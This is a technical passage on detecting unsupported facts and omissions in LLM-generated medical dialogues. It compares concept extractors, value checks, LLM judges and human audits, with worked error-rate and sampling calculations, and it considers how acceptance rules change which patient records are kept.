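The extractor keeps only some kinds of UMLS entry, including symptoms, findings, diseases, procedures, drugs and foods. It has no category for body parts, relatives or lengths of time. In the chest-pain case, the comparison therefore omits the man's age, his sex and the 30 minutes since the pain began. If the extractor finds everything else, it returns seven concepts from the record and nine from the dialogue.

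| Record | Dialogue | Result |
|---|---|---|
| chest pain | chest pain | Identical |
| aspirin | aspirin | Identical |
| blood pressure | blood pressure | Identical |
| pulse | pulse | Identical |
| oxygen saturation | oxygen saturation | Identical |
| hypertension | high blood pressure | Paired by meaning |
| lisinopril | | Missing |
| | penicillin allergy | Hallucinated |
| | arm pain | Hallucinated |
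| | heart attack | Hallucinated |

The program finds all three added facts and the omission, but its scores are lower than the ones a person would give. Concept precision is 6/9 (67%) instead of 75%, and recall is 6/7 (86%) instead of 90%, because the three facts left out of its counts were all correct in the dialogue.

The 0.8 threshold sets how similar two terms' embeddings must be for the terms to count as the same. Terms that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar embeddings, so two blood-pressure drugs such as lisinopril and losartan could easily be matched. If the patient in the dialogue takes losartan and the similarity is above 0.8, the program pairs losartan with the lisinopril in the record and reports neither the added drug nor the missing one. A higher threshold would prevent some of these errors, but it would also reject more harmless rewordings. Ge and colleagues give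 results only for 0.8.

### What a list of concepts leaves out

A sentence usually contains more information about a concept than just its name. Each of these invented lines could appear in a dialogue written from the chest-pain record.

| Line in the dialogue | Concept | Program's result | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient: "I don't have any chest pain." | chest pain | Match | Contradiction |
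| Patient: "My brother has high blood pressure." | high blood pressure | Match | Added fact |
| Patient: "The chest pain started three days ago." | chest pain | Match | Contradiction |
| Medic: "I gave him 81 mg of aspirin." | aspirin | Match | Contradiction |
| Medic: "Any nausea?" | nausea | Hallucinated | No added fact |

**Negation** is probably the most serious gap, because medical records often state what a patient does not have. If the allergy field reads "no known drug allergies" and the patient in the dialogue says he has a drug allergy, both lists may contain "drug allergy", and the program would then report a match.

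QuickUMLS has no function for detecting negation, according to *Clinical concept recognition*, an evaluation of programs that extract medical concepts. MedSpaCy can detect it, but Ge and colleagues don't describe a negation step in their checker, and adding one might not help much. *A Large Language Model to Detect Negated Expressions in Radiology Reports* tested MedSpaCy on 2,800 terms, and MedSpaCy was wrong about whether the term was negated for 650 of them (23%). Only 387 of the terms were negated, so a program that ignored negation would have made fewer errors. CAN-BERT, a language model, got 179 wrong (6%).

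Those were written reports, where the negation is usually in the same sentence as the term. In a dialogue, the medic may ask "Any shortness of breath?" and the patient may answer "No", so the program has to combine two turns to determine what the patient claimed.

The lists don't record who said what. If the patient stated his own oxygen saturation, which he would have no way of knowing, the concept would still match.

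A question can cause a false alarm, as "Any nausea?" does in the table, or hide an omission. If the medic asks "Do you take lisinopril?" and a bystander interrupts before the patient answers, the program still counts lisinopril as present because the question mentions it. The rules on history-taking forbid leading questions like this one, which should make such cases rarer.

### How often the checker is wrong

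Ge and colleagues measured the extractor and the matching step separately, using 43 cases that they had annotated by hand.

| What they tested | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting concepts | 74.26% | 62.29% |
| Detecting hallucinated concepts | 81.52% | 86.00% |
| Detecting missing concepts | 83.74% | 85.23% |

These figures measure the checker's accuracy, not the dialogues'. The extractor's recall is the share of hand-annotated concepts it found, so it missed about 38% of them. Its precision is the share of its output that the annotators also marked, so about a quarter of what it extracted was wrong. In the other two rows, recall is the share of real errors the program reported, and precision is the share of its reports that were correct.

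The researchers tested the matching step on lists of concepts, not on dialogues. They took the list that the program had extracted from each record and deleted, inserted and replaced items until it had ten false concepts and ten missing ones. The program then compared this corrupted list with the original. The 86.00% therefore measures how well the program spots a false concept that is already on a list, not how well it finds one in a patient's speech.

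With ten false concepts per record, those percentages mean about 8.6 correct reports and two false alarms. The false alarms are puzzling because an unaltered concept should match its own copy exactly. The researchers may have run the extractor again on the corrupted version. If so, the 86% already includes some extraction errors.

To catch an added fact in a dialogue, the program must first extract it and then correctly leave it unpaired. Multiplying the two recall figures gives a rough estimate for the whole process:

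0.6229 × 0.86 ≈ 0.54

The estimate assumes that the two steps fail independently. It also assumes that added facts are as easy to extract as other concepts, and as easy to tell apart from the record as the false concepts in the test.

These assumptions are questionable. "Penicillin allergy" is a standard term that the extractor should find more often than average, but "it goes down my arm" is not. The estimate would fall to 43% if the extractor found only 50% of the added facts in patients' everyday speech, and rise to 69% if it found 80%. Real additions may also be harder to match correctly than the planted ones, since a language model tends to add things that fit the case. For example, arm pain is closer in meaning to chest pain than a randomly chosen false concept would be.

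If the program catches 54% of added facts, a dialogue with one added fact has a 46% chance of passing as clean. In the chest-pain dialogue, which has three added facts, the program would catch all three about 15% of the time and none about 10% of the time.

The extractor can also cause false alarms, in which the program rejects a correct statement. Suppose the medic's note abbreviates hypertension as "HTN" and the extractor misses it. When the patient mentions his high blood pressure, the program finds no match among the concepts extracted from the note and labels the statement hallucinated. If the developer uses these reports for revision, the generator is then told to remove a true fact.

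A concept that appears in both texts has four possible outcomes. The percentages below assume that the extractor finds 62.29% of the concepts in each text and that its errors in one text are independent of its errors in the other.

| | Found in the dialogue | Overlooked in the dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| **Found in the record** | Match (39%) | False report of a missing concept (23%) |
| **Overlooked in the record** | False report of a hallucinated concept (23%) | No report (14%) |

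If this were accurate, about 38% of the correct concepts that the extractor found in a dialogue would have no match among those it found in the record, and even a perfect dialogue would score only about 62% for precision. The plain prompt's dialogues, which human raters scored at 68% for precision, would score about 42%. Their actual automatic score was 71%, so the extractor must tend to find or miss the same concepts in both texts, which makes sense because dialogues often reuse the record's words. Loose matching could also have produced some of the matches. False alarms of this kind are therefore less common than the table suggests, and they probably occur mostly where a patient rephrases the record in everyday language.

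### Using one extractor to revise and to score

The same extractor guides the revisions and produces the automatic scores, so an added fact that it misses can survive the revisions without affecting the score. For example, if the patient says "Dad's heart gave out at fifty" and the extractor finds no concept in that sentence, the checker won't flag it, and the dialogue can still score 100% for precision.

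Revision can also raise the score without making a dialogue more accurate. If the patient says "my blood pressure pill", the extractor may mark lisinopril as missing. Replacing the phrase with "lisinopril" raises the score, but the original was already correct and sounded more like a patient.

The human ratings suggest that this circularity did not distort the main comparison much. Automatic precision was higher than human-rated precision by 2.6 points for the full pipeline and by 3.3 to 7.6 points for the five methods that did not use the checker. If the revisions had mainly fitted the dialogues to the extractor, the pipeline should have had the largest difference. The comparison is rough because only the automatic scores cover the full dataset.

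Ge and colleagues' tests of the individual checkers have no human ratings, so the problem is harder to rule out in those tests. The pipeline scored 94.27% for precision with the concept checker alone, but that checker contains the extractor used to calculate the score. The LLM judges provide better evidence because they don't use the extractor. They rated groundedness at 92.88% with only the concept checker and 81.14% with only the topic-order checker, which suggests that the concept checker does remove unsupported content.

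A developer can avoid the circularity by scoring the data with a different extractor or by having people check a sample. It would also help to plant errors in the dialogues themselves instead of in lists of concepts. The developer could insert a line such as "I'm allergic to penicillin" into dialogues in which reviewers found no unsupported facts, then count how often the program reports it. This would test extraction and matching together and replace the 54% estimate with a measurement. Some of the planted lines should use everyday language, or the measured detection rate will be too high.

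### Comparing exact values

A program can check numbers, dates, codes and drug names more strictly than other concepts. It converts each value in the dialogue to a standard form, so that "one fifty-eight over ninety-two" becomes 158/92, and compares it with the corresponding field in the record. For drugs, it needs a table that links brand names to generic ones.

| Error in the chest-pain dialogue | Concept matching | Value check |
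|---|---|---|
| Penicillin allergy | Caught | Caught, because no drug field contains penicillin |
| Pain in the left arm | Caught, unless it pairs with another pain | Missed |
| Father's heart attack | Caught | Missed |
| Lisinopril left out | Caught | Caught |
| Pulse of 140 instead of 104 | Missed | Caught |
| 81 mg of aspirin instead of 324 mg | Missed | Caught |
| Patient denies chest pain | Missed | Missed |

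(The table assumes that the extractor finds every concept and that the value check links every number to the right field.)

The program has to compare the record and the dialogue in both directions. Moser and colleagues searched their German ambulance dialogues for each value in the record, which finds omissions. To find additions, the program has to search the record for each value in the dialogue. Ambulance conversations contain many harmless numbers that aren't in the record. In the rules that Ge and colleagues wrote, for example, a medic counts "1, 2, 3" before pricking the patient's finger and describes a pain scale from 0 to 10. The program therefore has to identify what each number refers to. Otherwise it will reject harmless lines, and it may accept a street number of 104 as the patient's pulse.

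*ClinTraceBench* (Wang, Zhao and Zhao, 2026) makes value errors less likely by using fixed templates for structured details, such as dates, laboratory values, diagnosis codes and drugs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote most of the text. The dialogues are based on the hospital records of 400 patients from MIMIC-IV, and each covers several visits between a patient and a clinician. The templates give the model little opportunity to change a value, and the checking program can search for known wording. However, they are likely to make the speech repetitive, which may be acceptable when a clinician goes through test results but would suit an ambulance crew less well.

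A program then tested each dialogue against ten hard rules and three soft ones, and 385 of the 400 dialogues passed. Wang and colleagues do not list the rules individually, but they report that the dialogues cover at least 98% of the key laboratory results, admissions, procedures and diagnoses. Pass rates were between 99.8% and 100% for the checks for invented values, reference ranges, diagnosis codes and drugs.

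These results are very good for the kinds of fact they cover, but the check would not detect an invented symptom or sick relative. The results also appear to come from the program that selected the dialogues, so they have the same circularity as Ge and colleagues' automatic scores. Even when 99.8% of values pass, a fair number of dialogues can be flawed. If a dialogue contained 100 values and errors were independent, it would have an 18% chance of at least one error. A count of 100 values is plausible because the median patient in the dataset has ten visits.

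Wang and colleagues built the dataset to test how well AI systems answer questions about long medical histories, and they wrote 6,271 questions for it. They checked 370 of these by hand and agreed with the automatic answer key on 366, which gives the paper's most prominent accuracy figure, 98.92%. This figure measures the accuracy of the answer key rather than the dialogues, so an added fact that none of the questions cover would not affect it.

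The program also sorts the events in the record into those the dialogue covers and those it misses. Of the questions, 1,500 ask about missed events, and the correct answer to these is "insufficient information". This is a good use for omissions, but it depends on the program finding every mention of an event. If the program overlooks a potassium result that the clinician mentions in passing, a correct answer about that result will be marked wrong.

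*LingVarBench* (Mohammadi, Paldhe and colleagues, 2026) deals with the many ways people say the same value aloud. The researchers work for a company that automates healthcare phone calls, and they wanted synthetic answers to improve the prompts that extract details such as dates of birth and ZIP codes. A language model first invents a value, such as the ZIP code 94101, and writes answers that express it in different ways, for instance digit by digit, with repetition or with a correction halfway through. The same model then checks whether each answer contains the value.

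The filter accepts "nine four one zero one" and also "nine four nine four one zero one", in which the caller starts again. It rejects "nineteen forty one zero one". A simple program that joined the digits and required exactly 94101 would wrongly reject the second version, which is a good reason to use a model here.

But the filter is instructed to accept an answer if the intended value appears "at any point". If the intended value is 94101 and a caller says "nine four one zero one, sorry, nine four one zero two", the answer passes even though the caller has changed the value to 94102. A model trained on this pair would learn to ignore corrections. In the ambulance case, the same rule would accept an answer in which a medic reads the pulse as 104 and then changes it to 140.

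Dates have a similar problem. The instructions allow "11524" for January 15, 2024, but the same digits could equally mean November 5, 2024. The filter also ignores content beyond the value. For names, the writing prompt includes an instruction to add a realistic surname to the first name. This invention is allowed because the surname is not part of the target.

Mohammadi and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of samples were invalid. The model may have written accurate answers, or the filter may have been lenient. It is hard to tell which, because the same model wrote and filtered the answers. Their results on real phone calls are more reassuring. With GPT-4, a prompt tuned only on the synthetic answers extracted names with 90% accuracy, compared with 78% for an untuned prompt, though the gain for ZIP codes was only about one point. The method covers six fields and only direct answers to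 a question, so it avoids cases like "same as last time", where the value never appears in the answer.

A stricter filter would hide the intended value from the model. The model would extract the ZIP code that the caller finally settled on, and an ordinary program would compare it with the intended one. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest requiring exact recovery of the value as one way to tighten their check. For the caller who corrected the last digit, a model that read the answer properly would return 94102, and the check would fail because the intended value was 94101.

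## Checking with language-model judges and human reviewers

Developers often use an LLM judge to compare a dialogue with its record because a language model can interpret a line such as "Dad's heart gave out at fifty", which a program that matches concepts can't. Judges agree with people about most lines, largely because most lines contain no error, but they are much less reliable at detecting unsupported content. In one comparison, the judge found about half of the unsupported content that human annotators found, so developers still need people to check a sample.

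### Grading an utterance

Ge and colleagues give their judge the ePCR and a single utterance, labelled with its speaker. The judge lists the medical claims in the utterance and grades the support for each claim on the four-grade scale, from "exact" to "none". If any major claim gets "none", the whole utterance fails. The judge also writes a short reason for its verdict.

Applied to three lines from the chest-pain dialogue, the method gives these results:

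| Line | Claims and grades | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Medic's partner: "Pulse is 104, a bit fast." | Pulse of 104: exact. Fast pulse: inferable | Grounded |
| Patient: "I've got high blood pressure, and I'm allergic to penicillin." | High blood pressure: equivalent in meaning. Penicillin allergy: none | Not grounded |
| Patient: "The pain goes down my left arm." | Pain in left arm: none | Not grounded |

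The third verdict is the least certain, because a lenient judge could accept the arm pain as a clinical inference. The prompt also doesn't define a "major" claim, so a judge could notice that the patient mentions an unrecorded ibuprofen tablet and still pass the line.

A more serious problem is that the groundedness prompt omits the rest of the conversation. Suppose the medic asks "Are you allergic to any medicines?" and the patient replies "No, nothing." On its own, the reply contains no medical claim, so the judge has no reason to fail it. But the denial is an added fact because the allergy field is blank. The prompt that checks speaker roles includes the full dialogue, and the groundedness prompt could easily include it too.

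### Checking claims against a patient's history

Mansouri and colleagues built a checker for simulated patients that receives the doctor's question along with the patient's reply. It works in three steps:

1. A language model splits the reply into separate medical claims. It keeps the patient's wording and drops filler, emotion and questions.
2. A program converts each claim into an embedding and retrieves the five closest entries from an index of about 100,000 medical terms. Each entry shows whether it belongs to this patient's history. Many also list details such as a drug's class and the conditions it treats.
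3. The language model compares the claims with these entries and with the patient's full record. It marks each claim as a pass or a fabrication, and a single fabrication sends the reply back for revision.

In the worked example, the patient has chest pain, does not have diabetes, and takes metoprolol, a beta blocker that treats high blood pressure.

| Patient's words | Close entries, with similarity | In this patient's history? | Verdict |
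|---|---|---|---|
| "my blood pressure pill" | Antihypertensive therapy (0.58) | No | Pass |
| | Metoprolol (0.53) | Yes | |
| "my diabetes pill" | Metformin (0.68) | No | Fabrication |
| | Antidiabetic medication (0.65) | No | |

The diabetes pill fails the check because the patient's record contains no diabetes diagnosis and neither that pill nor any other drug of its class. The simulator then receives a list of the patient's actual drugs and tries again.

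String matching rejects any wording that isn't in the record, so it would reject both phrases and be right only about the diabetes pill. A similarity threshold would do worse here, because the false claim matches metformin more closely than the true claim matches metoprolol. The checker gets both right by identifying whose history the entry belongs to.

The rule that allows everyday speech also allows some added facts. A claim can pass if a retrieved drug treats a condition in the record. For example, the chest-pain patient has hypertension and his record lists only lisinopril, but the rule would allow him to say he takes losartan, another blood-pressure drug.

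Mansouri and colleagues tested the checker on 200 claims labelled by two clinicians. It caught 71 of the 79 fabrications and wrongly flagged 5 of the 121 supported claims. The eight it missed all shared a drug class or a body site with something in the record. This pattern is worrying for generated dialogues because language models tend to add details that fit the case.

The checker also passes claims it classifies as too vague to verify, such as "I feel weird". It treats a claim as too vague if no entry has a similarity of at least 0.55 to it, so an invented symptom described in unfamiliar slang could also pass.

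### What a rubric should exempt

A medic who says "aspirin helps stop clots" has added a fact that isn't in the ePCR, but it is general medical knowledge rather than a claim about the patient. A rubric should explicitly exempt such statements, or some judges will flag them and others won't.

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) tested five judges on an AI coach for dental hygiene students. Its rubric scores faithfulness and hallucination separately. An answer can be faithful if it relies on the scenario and "established clinical knowledge". The hallucination score covers invented claims, patient details that nobody provided and claims that the scenario doesn't support. The remark about aspirin would therefore count as faithful, but a judge that applies the rubric literally could also flag it as a hallucination.

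The judges differed enormously on hallucination. They read the same 200 answers from one version of the coach, with these results:

| Judge | Answers flagged for hallucination |
|---|---|
| Granite-4.2-30B | 4.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 39% |

The overlap between the two scores may explain some of this spread. No dental expert graded the answers, so it is unclear which judge was most accurate. Across the answers from two versions of the coach, 32% of GPT-6.1 Sol's flags were not confirmed by any other judge. A majority vote would discard those flags, but some could mark real errors that the other four judges missed.

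DeShong and colleagues also had an accidental test of whether judges detect obvious failures. Thirty-five answers ran on until they hit the length limit, and nearly all ended in repeated, unrelated or fabricated text. Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged 51% of them for hallucination, compared with 18% of the complete answers from the same two versions of the coach. Granite-4.2-30B flagged 6% of the cut-off answers and 4% of the complete ones. A developer can easily run a similar test by giving a candidate judge some deliberately corrupted dialogues.

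A rubric for ambulance dialogues should also exempt questions, requests for consent and anything on the developer's list of permitted inventions. The exemption for general knowledge must not cover claims about the patient. "Heart pain often spreads to the arm" is general knowledge, but "that's why your arm hurts" is a claim about the cause of this man's pain.

### How well judges agree with people

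Ge and colleagues compared two judges with their human reviewer on the 43 hand-checked cases. For groundedness, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.671 for Qwen3-235B and 0.644 for Llama-3.3-70B. The formula is

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Suppose a judge and a reviewer each mark 100 of 1,000 utterances as ungrounded, and 70 of these are the same utterances. They disagree on 60 utterances, or 6%. If each had picked 100 at random, they would have disagreed on 18% on average (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). Alpha is therefore 1 − 6/18, or 0.67. With an alpha of 0.67, the two can agree on 94% of utterances even though the judge misses 30% of those the reviewer marked.

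A common convention treats 0.8 as reliable and about 0.667 as the minimum for tentative conclusions. One judge barely meets that minimum, and the other falls just short of it.

Agreement was probably much lower on the full pipeline's dialogues, the ones a developer would use. The reviewer marked 0.8% of utterances in these dialogues as ungrounded, while the judges marked 7.2% over the whole dataset. If the judges were equally strict on the reviewed cases, they disagreed with the reviewer on at least 6.4% of utterances. Chance alone would produce disagreement on about 7.6%, so alpha would be at most about 0.16. The published figures may mostly reflect agreement about the weaker methods, whose errors are more common.

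Human reviewers also disagree about unsupported claims. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) compared hospital summaries with patients' records. For each statement, a program retrieved relevant facts from the record, and a language-model judge labelled the statement "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Not Addressed". Three clinicians also labelled each statement independently. On single claims from model-written summaries, the clinicians agreed with one another 88.5% of the time, and the judge agreed with their consensus 88.8% of the time.

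Agreement among the three clinicians fell to 34.0% on claims that at least one of them had marked "Not Supported". Part of this drop comes from the selection itself, which excludes every claim that all three considered supported. When one clinician dissents, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, so agreement is 33%. The 34.0% is therefore about what we would see if nearly all of these claims had split the clinicians two to one.

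The judge was also poor at distinguishing added facts from contradictions. "Not Addressed" is the closest label to an added fact, while "Not Supported" covers contradictions and partly supported statements. One of the best versions of the judge never labeled a model-written sentence "Not Addressed". A judge like this can help find errors, but it isn't reliable for counting added facts and contradictions separately.

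### Why overall accuracy hides rare errors

In an invented example, a judge checks 1,000 claims, of which 20 are unsupported.

| | Judge flags the claim | Judge passes the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 6 | 14 |
| Supported | 4 | 976 |

The judge is right about 982 of the 1,000 claims, so its accuracy is 98.2%, but it misses 14 of the 20 unsupported claims, or 70%. A judge that passed every claim would be 98.0% accurate.

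The F1 score for unsupported claims reveals the problem. F1 combines the precision P and the recall R of the judge's flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Here P is 6/10 and R is 6/20, which gives an F1 of 0.40.

Shawon and colleagues found the same pattern with their simulated patients. Their judge, Claude Opus 4.6, had an F1 of 0.93 over all medical concepts but only 0.58 on unsupported ones, where the two human annotators scored 0.75 against each other. The judge flagged 76 concepts as unsupported, and the annotators' final list had 109. An F1 of 0.58 implies that about 54 concepts were on both lists, so the judge found about half of the unsupported concepts, and about 70% of its flags were correct.

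When errors are rare, even a good checker produces mostly false alarms. In the test by Mansouri and colleagues, 93% of the checker's flags were correct, but fabrications made up 40% of the claims. Suppose the checker had the same error rates on 1,000 claims of which 2% were fabricated. It would correctly flag about 18 and wrongly flag about 40, so 31% of its flags would be correct, and a developer who deleted every flagged line would mostly delete good ones.

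### Judges that resemble the generator

A judge model may share the generator's mistakes. If a model associates heart attacks with arm pain strongly enough to add arm pain to a dialogue, a related model could easily grade that detail as "inferable".

The ambulance study contains a hint of this. Qwen3-235B judged dialogues that Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B had written with the simplest prompt. It rated groundedness at 76.9% for Qwen3-32B, which belongs to its own family, and 62.6% for Llama-3.3-70B, a gap of 14 points. Concept precision, which doesn't depend on a judge, differed by only 3 points. The judge may have favoured its own family, but the two measures use different units, and Llama may instead have spread its errors over more lines. Ge and colleagues don't report how the Llama judge rated the same dialogues.

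Mansouri and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B both to write the patient's replies and to check them. They got similar results with a Qwen model in both roles, and argue that the design matters more than the model family. But each run used the same model for writing and checking, so this doesn't show whether a checker from another family would catch more errors. The checker's high recall against clinicians' labels is better evidence that it didn't simply accept replies written by the same model.

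DeShong and colleagues tested whether the Qwen judge favoured a Qwen-based coach over a Granite-based one, and found no favouritism. They compared its scores with those of a neutral judge, Gemma-4-31B-it. The gap between the two coaches' hallucination scores differed by 0.5 percentage points from one judge to the other (95% confidence interval −6.5 to +7.5), so the study could have missed a bias of several points.

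Using a judge from a different model family than the generator is a sensible precaution, but it isn't enough. Shawon and colleagues paired a GPT-4.1 simulator with a Claude judge, and the judge still missed about half of the unsupported concepts.

Judges can also make up rules. Ge and colleagues checked their style judge's critiques by hand and found that 77% were correct. About 16% of the incorrect ones cited a rule that didn't exist. One such rule required the dispatcher to give exact scene details and patient demographics in the first turn. Following this rule might require a generator to invent those details, so the check itself could introduce unsupported facts.

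### A human audit

A human audit should sample both the utterances that the judge flagged and the ones it passed. In this form of stratified sampling, the developer samples each group separately and weights the results by group size. In an invented example, a judge has checked 10,000 utterances.

| Judge's verdict | Utterances | Reviewed by people | Errors found | Estimated errors in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
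| Flagged | 300 | 100 | 60 | 180 |
| Passed | 9,700 | 300 | 3 | 97 |

The estimated total is 277 errors, or 2.8% of utterances, and the judge caught about 65% of them. The estimate for the passed group is rough, because three errors in 300 is compatible with a true rate from 0.2% to 2.9%. The judge could therefore have missed between 20 and 280 errors. Reviewing more of the passed utterances would narrow this range. The developer can also divide the sample by diagnosis, patient persona and how much the record contains, to check whether errors are concentrated in a few groups.

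At least two people should review each item without seeing the judge's verdict or each other's. They then discuss their disagreements, and a third person settles any that remain. The 25 clinicians who labelled statements for Chung and colleagues spent 1,618 hours, or about 2.4 minutes per label. At that pace, two reviewers would need about 32 hours in total for the 400 utterances in the example, though ambulance records are shorter than hospital records and should be quicker to check.

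Independent reviews also help estimate how many errors both reviewers missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 8 of the first reviewer's 12, which suggests that the second reviewer finds about two-thirds of all errors. The estimated total is then about 10 ÷ (8/12) = 15, one more than the 14 distinct errors they found. The true total is probably higher, because errors that are hard for one reviewer to spot tend to be hard for the other.

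Reviewers need a written rule for what counts as "inferable" before they start. Under a strict rule, a claim would count only if it follows from the record by arithmetic, by definition or by a reference range listed in the rule.

| Claim about the chest-pain patient | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| He is over 65 | Accept | Arithmetic from his age |
| His pulse is fast | Accept | The rule names 100 as the upper limit for adults |
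| He has no aspirin allergy | Reject | The allergy field is blank |
| He takes aspirin every day | Reject | The record shows only one dose |
| His left arm hurts | Reject | Typical of a heart attack, but not in the record |

**Sample size.** If reviewers find no errors in n items, the true error rate p is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This rule of three comes from setting the chance of finding no errors, (1 − p)ⁿ, to 5%. Finding no errors in 300 items puts the limit at about 1%, and finding one error raises it to about 1.6%.

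The items have to be independent, and utterances from the same dialogue usually aren't. Suppose the 300 utterances come from only ten dialogues, 30 from each, and errors within a dialogue have a correlation of 0.1. The sample is then equivalent to about 300 ÷ (1 + 29 × 0.1) = 77 independent utterances, and the upper limit rises to about 3.9%. Taking one utterance from each of 300 dialogues avoids this, as long as the reviewers can read the surrounding lines.

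The rule also holds only if reviewers notice every error. Shawon and colleagues tested this by planting 292 subtle mistakes, such as replacing hypertension with prehypertension. Their agreement scores imply that annotators accepted roughly a fifth of these mistakes on average. If reviewers catch 80% of errors and find none in a sample of 300, the upper bound on the true rate is about 1.25% instead of 1%. A developer can measure the catch rate for an audit by planting known errors in the sample.

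## Deciding which dialogues to train on

A developer who finds errors in a dialogue can send it back for revision, discard it or train on it anyway. Revision keeps more of the data, but a revised dialogue can pass a weak check and still contain added facts. Discarding is simpler, but it can remove dialogues about the patients with the sparsest records. The choice also depends on the trained model's task. An invented allergy spoils a training example for a model that fills in forms but may do little harm to one that predicts a diagnosis.

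### Revising until the checks pass

In the ambulance pipeline, the model revises each plan and first draft until a program finds no errors in the concepts or the order of topics. Ge and colleagues report that this took 4.3 attempts on average. The model then makes at most five attempts at the editing stage. A dialogue that still fails after the fifth attempt apparently stays in the dataset, since 4,414 records produced 4,414 dialogues.

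Many of the finished dialogues probably failed the concept check. The automatic scores come from the same extractor that the checker uses, so a dialogue that passed should score 100% for both precision and recall. The averages were 93.7% for precision and 73.7% for recall. More than half of the dialogues must therefore have failed, unless those that failed left out more than half of their concepts on average. Some of these failures will be false alarms.

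Drafts had to pass the concept check before editing, so either the editing reintroduced errors or the earlier stages were less strict than the paper describes. A developer can guard against the first problem by saving the last version that passed and using that version if editing fails.

Ge and colleagues also ran the pipeline without checks. They report that checking improved concept precision by 5.7%, concept recall by 15.6% and groundedness by 12.7%. They don't say whether these are percentage points or relative gains, which would imply different scores for the unchecked dialogues.

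| Measure | All checks | No checks, if the gains are points | No checks, if the gains are relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept precision (automatic) | 93.7% | 88.0% | 88.6% |
| Concept recall (automatic) | 73.7% | 58.1% | 63.8% |
| Groundedness (LLM judges) | 92.8% | 80.1% | 82.4% |

The relative reading is more likely. Ge and colleagues say that the version with only the topic-order check had the lowest groundedness, 81.1%, in a comparison that includes the unchecked version. That would be wrong if the unchecked version had scored 80.1%. They also report a 38.4% gain on a logic score that runs from 1 to 5, which makes most sense as a relative gain.

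On either reading, the checks restored more facts than they removed. For every ten concepts in the record, they restored between 1.0 and 1.6 missing concepts and removed about 0.3 unsupported ones. This may be why diagnosis models did better when trained on dialogues that had only the concept check than on dialogues that had only the topic-order check or only the style critique. Ge and colleagues suggest that the concept check preserves the facts a diagnosis depends on.

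Revision seems to need a specific report of what is wrong. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, write discharge instructions from hospital notes. Clinicians found 29 hallucinations in the first drafts and 31 after the model revised them without an error report. They found 25 when the model revised with reports from a concept-matching program, and 22 with reports from a prompted detector. The counts are small, so chance could explain some of the differences.

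In *ProMed*, Ding, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried a stricter loop on a patient simulator. A checking model rejects any reply that ignores the question or goes beyond the patient's facts, and the simulator tries again until a reply passes. Among 500 replies from Qwen3-32B as the patient, the loop raised the share that were factual from 92.4% to 97.2%. The share that were relevant fell from 95.6% to 94.4%, a difference of only six replies. GPT-5 scored 96.8% for factuality without the loop, so a stronger model may achieve about as much as a checker. Ding and colleagues trained their AI doctor using a simulator without the loop, and about one in 13 of the simulator's replies was unsupported.

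More attempts can't make up for a check that misses errors. With independent errors in 2% of turns, only 13% of 100-turn dialogues are clean to begin with. If the check catches a share d of the added facts and raises no false alarms, a dialogue passes with probability

(1 − 0.02d)¹⁰⁰

The share of clean dialogues among those that pass is 0.98¹⁰⁰ / (1 − 0.02d)¹⁰⁰.

| Added facts the check catches | Dialogues that pass | Passing dialogues that are clean |
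|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 13% |
| 54% | 34% | 39% |
| 90% | 16% | 82% |

The middle row uses the rough estimate for the ambulance concept checker, and the last row uses the rate at which Mansouri and colleagues' checker caught fabrications. Generating new dialogues until one passes gives the developer more data, but with the weaker check, 61% of the accepted dialogues would still contain an added fact. Revision could make this worse, because rewording an added fact may hide it from the extractor.

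### Acceptance rules and the records they discard

In the clinical-note pipeline built by Fatehi and colleagues, GPT-4.1 writes a note and language-model evaluators score it. The pipeline accepts the note only if it meets four conditions, and it can leave a record without an accepted note. The same rule could apply to dialogues.

| Measure | Requirement | Error it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | At least 0.95 | Claims that the record doesn't support |
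| Completeness | At least 90 out of 100 | Omissions |
| Structural fidelity | At least 0.67 | Sections that don't fit together |
| Critical hallucinations | None | Serious unsupported claims |

The completeness condition prevents a note from passing if it leaves out most of the record. The accuracy condition still allows some unsupported claims, since a note with 40 claims could include two unsupported ones as long as the evaluators didn't consider them critical. A developer who uses this rule has to decide whether a given unsupported claim, such as an invented penicillin allergy, is critical.

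Of 1,485 notes, 69.4% passed in the first round. For each note that failed, the model then received the draft, corrections for each section and a list of passages to keep. Two such rounds raised the pass rate to 91.4%, and the pipeline discarded the other 128 notes (8.6%). The final drafts contained about 42 critical hallucinations. All of these must be in the discarded notes, because the rule allows none in an accepted note, but accepted notes could still contain critical hallucinations that the evaluators missed.

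Unsupported claims were easier to repair than omissions. Revision fixed 87% of the notes that failed only because of a critical hallucination and 79% of those that failed only on accuracy. It fixed half of the notes that failed on completeness, but there were only 16 of these. Checking was the main expense, at 7.6 cents per note compared with 2.0 cents for writing.

Fatehi and colleagues describe the discarded cases as "too sparse or ambiguous", but they don't report which patients the cases came from. Discarding cases can easily change the mix of patients. Suppose a developer has 800 full records and 200 sparse ones, and 95% of the full records yield an acceptable dialogue but only 60% of the sparse ones do. The final set has 760 dialogues from full records and 120 from sparse ones, so the sparse share drops from 20% to 14%.

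How sparse an ambulance record is depends partly on the patient's condition. An unconscious patient can't give a history, so the crew may leave the allergy, medication and pain fields blank. If the pipeline rejects many of these cases, the model trains on fewer of the patients whose diagnosis is most urgent. Rejections can also remove a large share of the examples of a rare diagnosis. The ambulance dataset has only seven allergic reactions, so losing three would remove 43% of them.

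Developers should therefore compare rejection rates by diagnosis and by the number of completed fields. Where the rate is high, a shorter minimum length or fewer required topics may help more than extra attempts. In the example above, the developer could also give each dialogue from a sparse record a weight of about 1.6 (0.95/0.60) in training. This restores the balance between the groups, but it can't add the kinds of cases that never passed.

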